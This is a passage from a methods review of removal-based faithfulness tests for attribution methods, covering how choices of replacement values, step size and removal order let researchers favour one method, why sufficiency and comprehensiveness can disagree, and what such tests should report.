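The most direct check on validity is to run the test on a model whose reliance on each feature is already known. The table with two identical columns is an example. Retraining can't show which column the original model uses, but it fails the same way in every run, so consistency checks wouldn't detect the fault.

Hedström and colleagues point out that testers can know which features a dataset's designer made informative without knowing which ones the model uses. This limits what they can learn from such a dataset. BlockMNIST partly avoids the problem because Shah and colleagues confirmed that blanking out the uninformative block left the predictions almost unchanged.

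The other limit is that researchers understand only simple models this well. Tomsett and colleagues tried building images from rules, as in puzzles that test human visual reasoning, so that they could work out the correct attribution maps. This required very simple models, and the results didn't match what they saw with larger networks. If a test fails on a simple model, there is reason to doubt it on any model. Passing is weaker evidence that the test works on a large network, where distribution shift and redundancy may be much worse.

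### Choosing settings to pick a winner

Every removal test involves choices with no agreed answer, so a researcher can try several and publish the most flattering result. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, did this openly. They allowed three replacements (blur and two kinds of noise), three step sizes, and the option of rescaling the attribution scores first. These common choices give 18 combinations.

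On handwritten digits, changing only the replacement values changed which method scored better. With uniform noise, plain gradients scored 20.23 and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) 25.19, where lower is better. With blur, gradients scored 22.96 and LRP 19.31.

They then searched for the combination that most favoured each method over the others. On a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods rank first.

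| Settings | LRP | Gradient | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour gradients | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Some of the winning margins are small, but a published table would still show the favoured method in bold.

The scores change so much between rows apparently because they add up the network's outputs over all the steps, so removing twice as many pixels at a time roughly halves the total even if the curve keeps the same shape. This probably also explains much of the improvement that Wickstrøm and colleagues report when they tune the settings for a single method, such as LRP's fall from 25.20 to 7.86 on handwritten digits. Dividing the total by the number of steps would remove this effect, but it wouldn't stop the order of the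 methods from changing.

The averages that Wickstrøm and colleagues report suggest there was more room for manipulation on ImageNet than they conclude. They conclude there was less room because gradients ranked first with the starting settings and in all three searches. Over all the combinations, however, gradients had the worst average rank of the three methods, so another method must have ranked first in some of the settings that the searches didn't select. The searches could miss those settings because they maximised differences between scores instead of looking for a change in which method ranked first.

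Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every acceptable combination and averaging the ranks, which they call the Mean Resilience Rank. This makes it harder to hide a convenient choice. But someone still has to decide which combinations are acceptable, and adding more versions of blur would shift the average towards methods that rank well under blur. Averaging over several poor replacements also gets no closer to the truth than using a single good one.

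The experiment did not vary the removal order, and the paper mentions doing so only as a possible extension. Judging by the reversal that Tomsett and colleagues found, varying the order would give a determined researcher even more freedom.

Another choice, examined in the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, is whether an attribution explains a particular class. With attention masking, Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.336 (lower is better) when it explained one class, well ahead of attention rollout (0.413), which doesn't distinguish between classes. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses to make the comparison more even, its score rose to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 of a random ranking. They infer that part of Grad-CAM's lead comes from its access to class information. That seems right, although the averaging also changed how Grad-CAM handled negative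 gradients, which may have weakened it in another way.

The other choice is how much of the curve to use. Over the full curve, Grad-CAM tied with gradient attention rollout. Over the first 30%, gradient attention rollout was slightly ahead (0.110 to 0.117), but the difference is well within the uncertainty. The paper also gives two deletion scores, 0.412 and 0.445, for the same method (GMAR) under what appears to be the same test. Poolpol and colleagues have released their code, so readers can look for the cause of the discrepancy.

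### Disagreement without error

Tomsett and colleagues took the weak correlations between tests as a sign that the tests don't measure the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this should be expected, because the term "faithfulness" doesn't fully specify a test. The test's designer still has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model would support the explanation, and how to combine the results.

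A three-word film review, "excellent, no faults", shows how two sound tests can disagree. Suppose that a model gives these probabilities that the review is positive:

| Words kept | Probability |
|---|---|
| excellent, no, faults | 0.9 |
| excellent | 0.9 |
| no, faults | 0.9 |
| no | 0.5 |
| excellent, faults | 0.6 |

One explanation highlights "excellent" and another highlights "no". Keeping only "excellent" leaves the model's score for its prediction unchanged, while keeping only "no" lowers it by 0.4, so "excellent" ranks higher on sufficiency. Removing "excellent" also leaves the score unchanged, while removing "no" lowers it by 0.3, so "no" ranks higher on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because "excellent" is enough for the prediction but removing "no" lowers the score more.

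More data or a better replacement wouldn't settle this disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues hold that the tester has to justify the choice by the purpose of the explanation. Their case study is the notice American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must state the principal reasons. They examine a bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons and find that the legal setting supports some of its choices and leaves others open.

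Their argument is conceptual, so it shows that such disagreements can happen but not how often they do. It is also not a reason to excuse every conflict between tests. When replacing removed pixels with grey instead of black reverses a ranking, the tester usually hasn't decided to ask a different question, and distribution shift remains a likely cause. Their framework covers tests that compare a fixed model's outputs, which excludes ROAR because it retrains the model.

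### What a removal test should report

A reader can interpret a removal test only if its authors report the following:

- **The question.** They should say whether the highlighted features are supposed to be enough for the prediction, necessary for it, or informative about the class in general.
- **The model.** This includes its accuracy, its outputs on the intact test inputs, and any retraining or fine-tuning for the test. A reader can then see whether the output had room to move and whether the tested model is the one the attribution explained.
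- **The output measured.** The probability of the predicted class, the probability of the true class and the raw score can all give different curves. The attribution should explain the same output that the test measures.
- **The replacement.** The exact value matters, including whether the tester applied it before or after normalisation, and so does the attribution's reference input. At least one other plausible replacement should appear alongside the main one.
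- **The removal procedure.** Readers need both removal orders, the size of each step, the stopping point, the treatment of negative scores, and whether the area is a total or an average over steps.
- **The controls.** Each combination of model, replacement and order needs its own random ranking. For images, a control with holes of a similar shape is also useful.
- **The spread of results.** The difference from the control on each input is more informative than two separate averages. It should come with a confidence interval that treats related inputs as one group, the share of inputs on which the attribution won, and the number of usable maps.
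- **The settings tried.** Authors should list every combination they ran, including those that favoured another method, and say whether they chose the main one before seeing the results.
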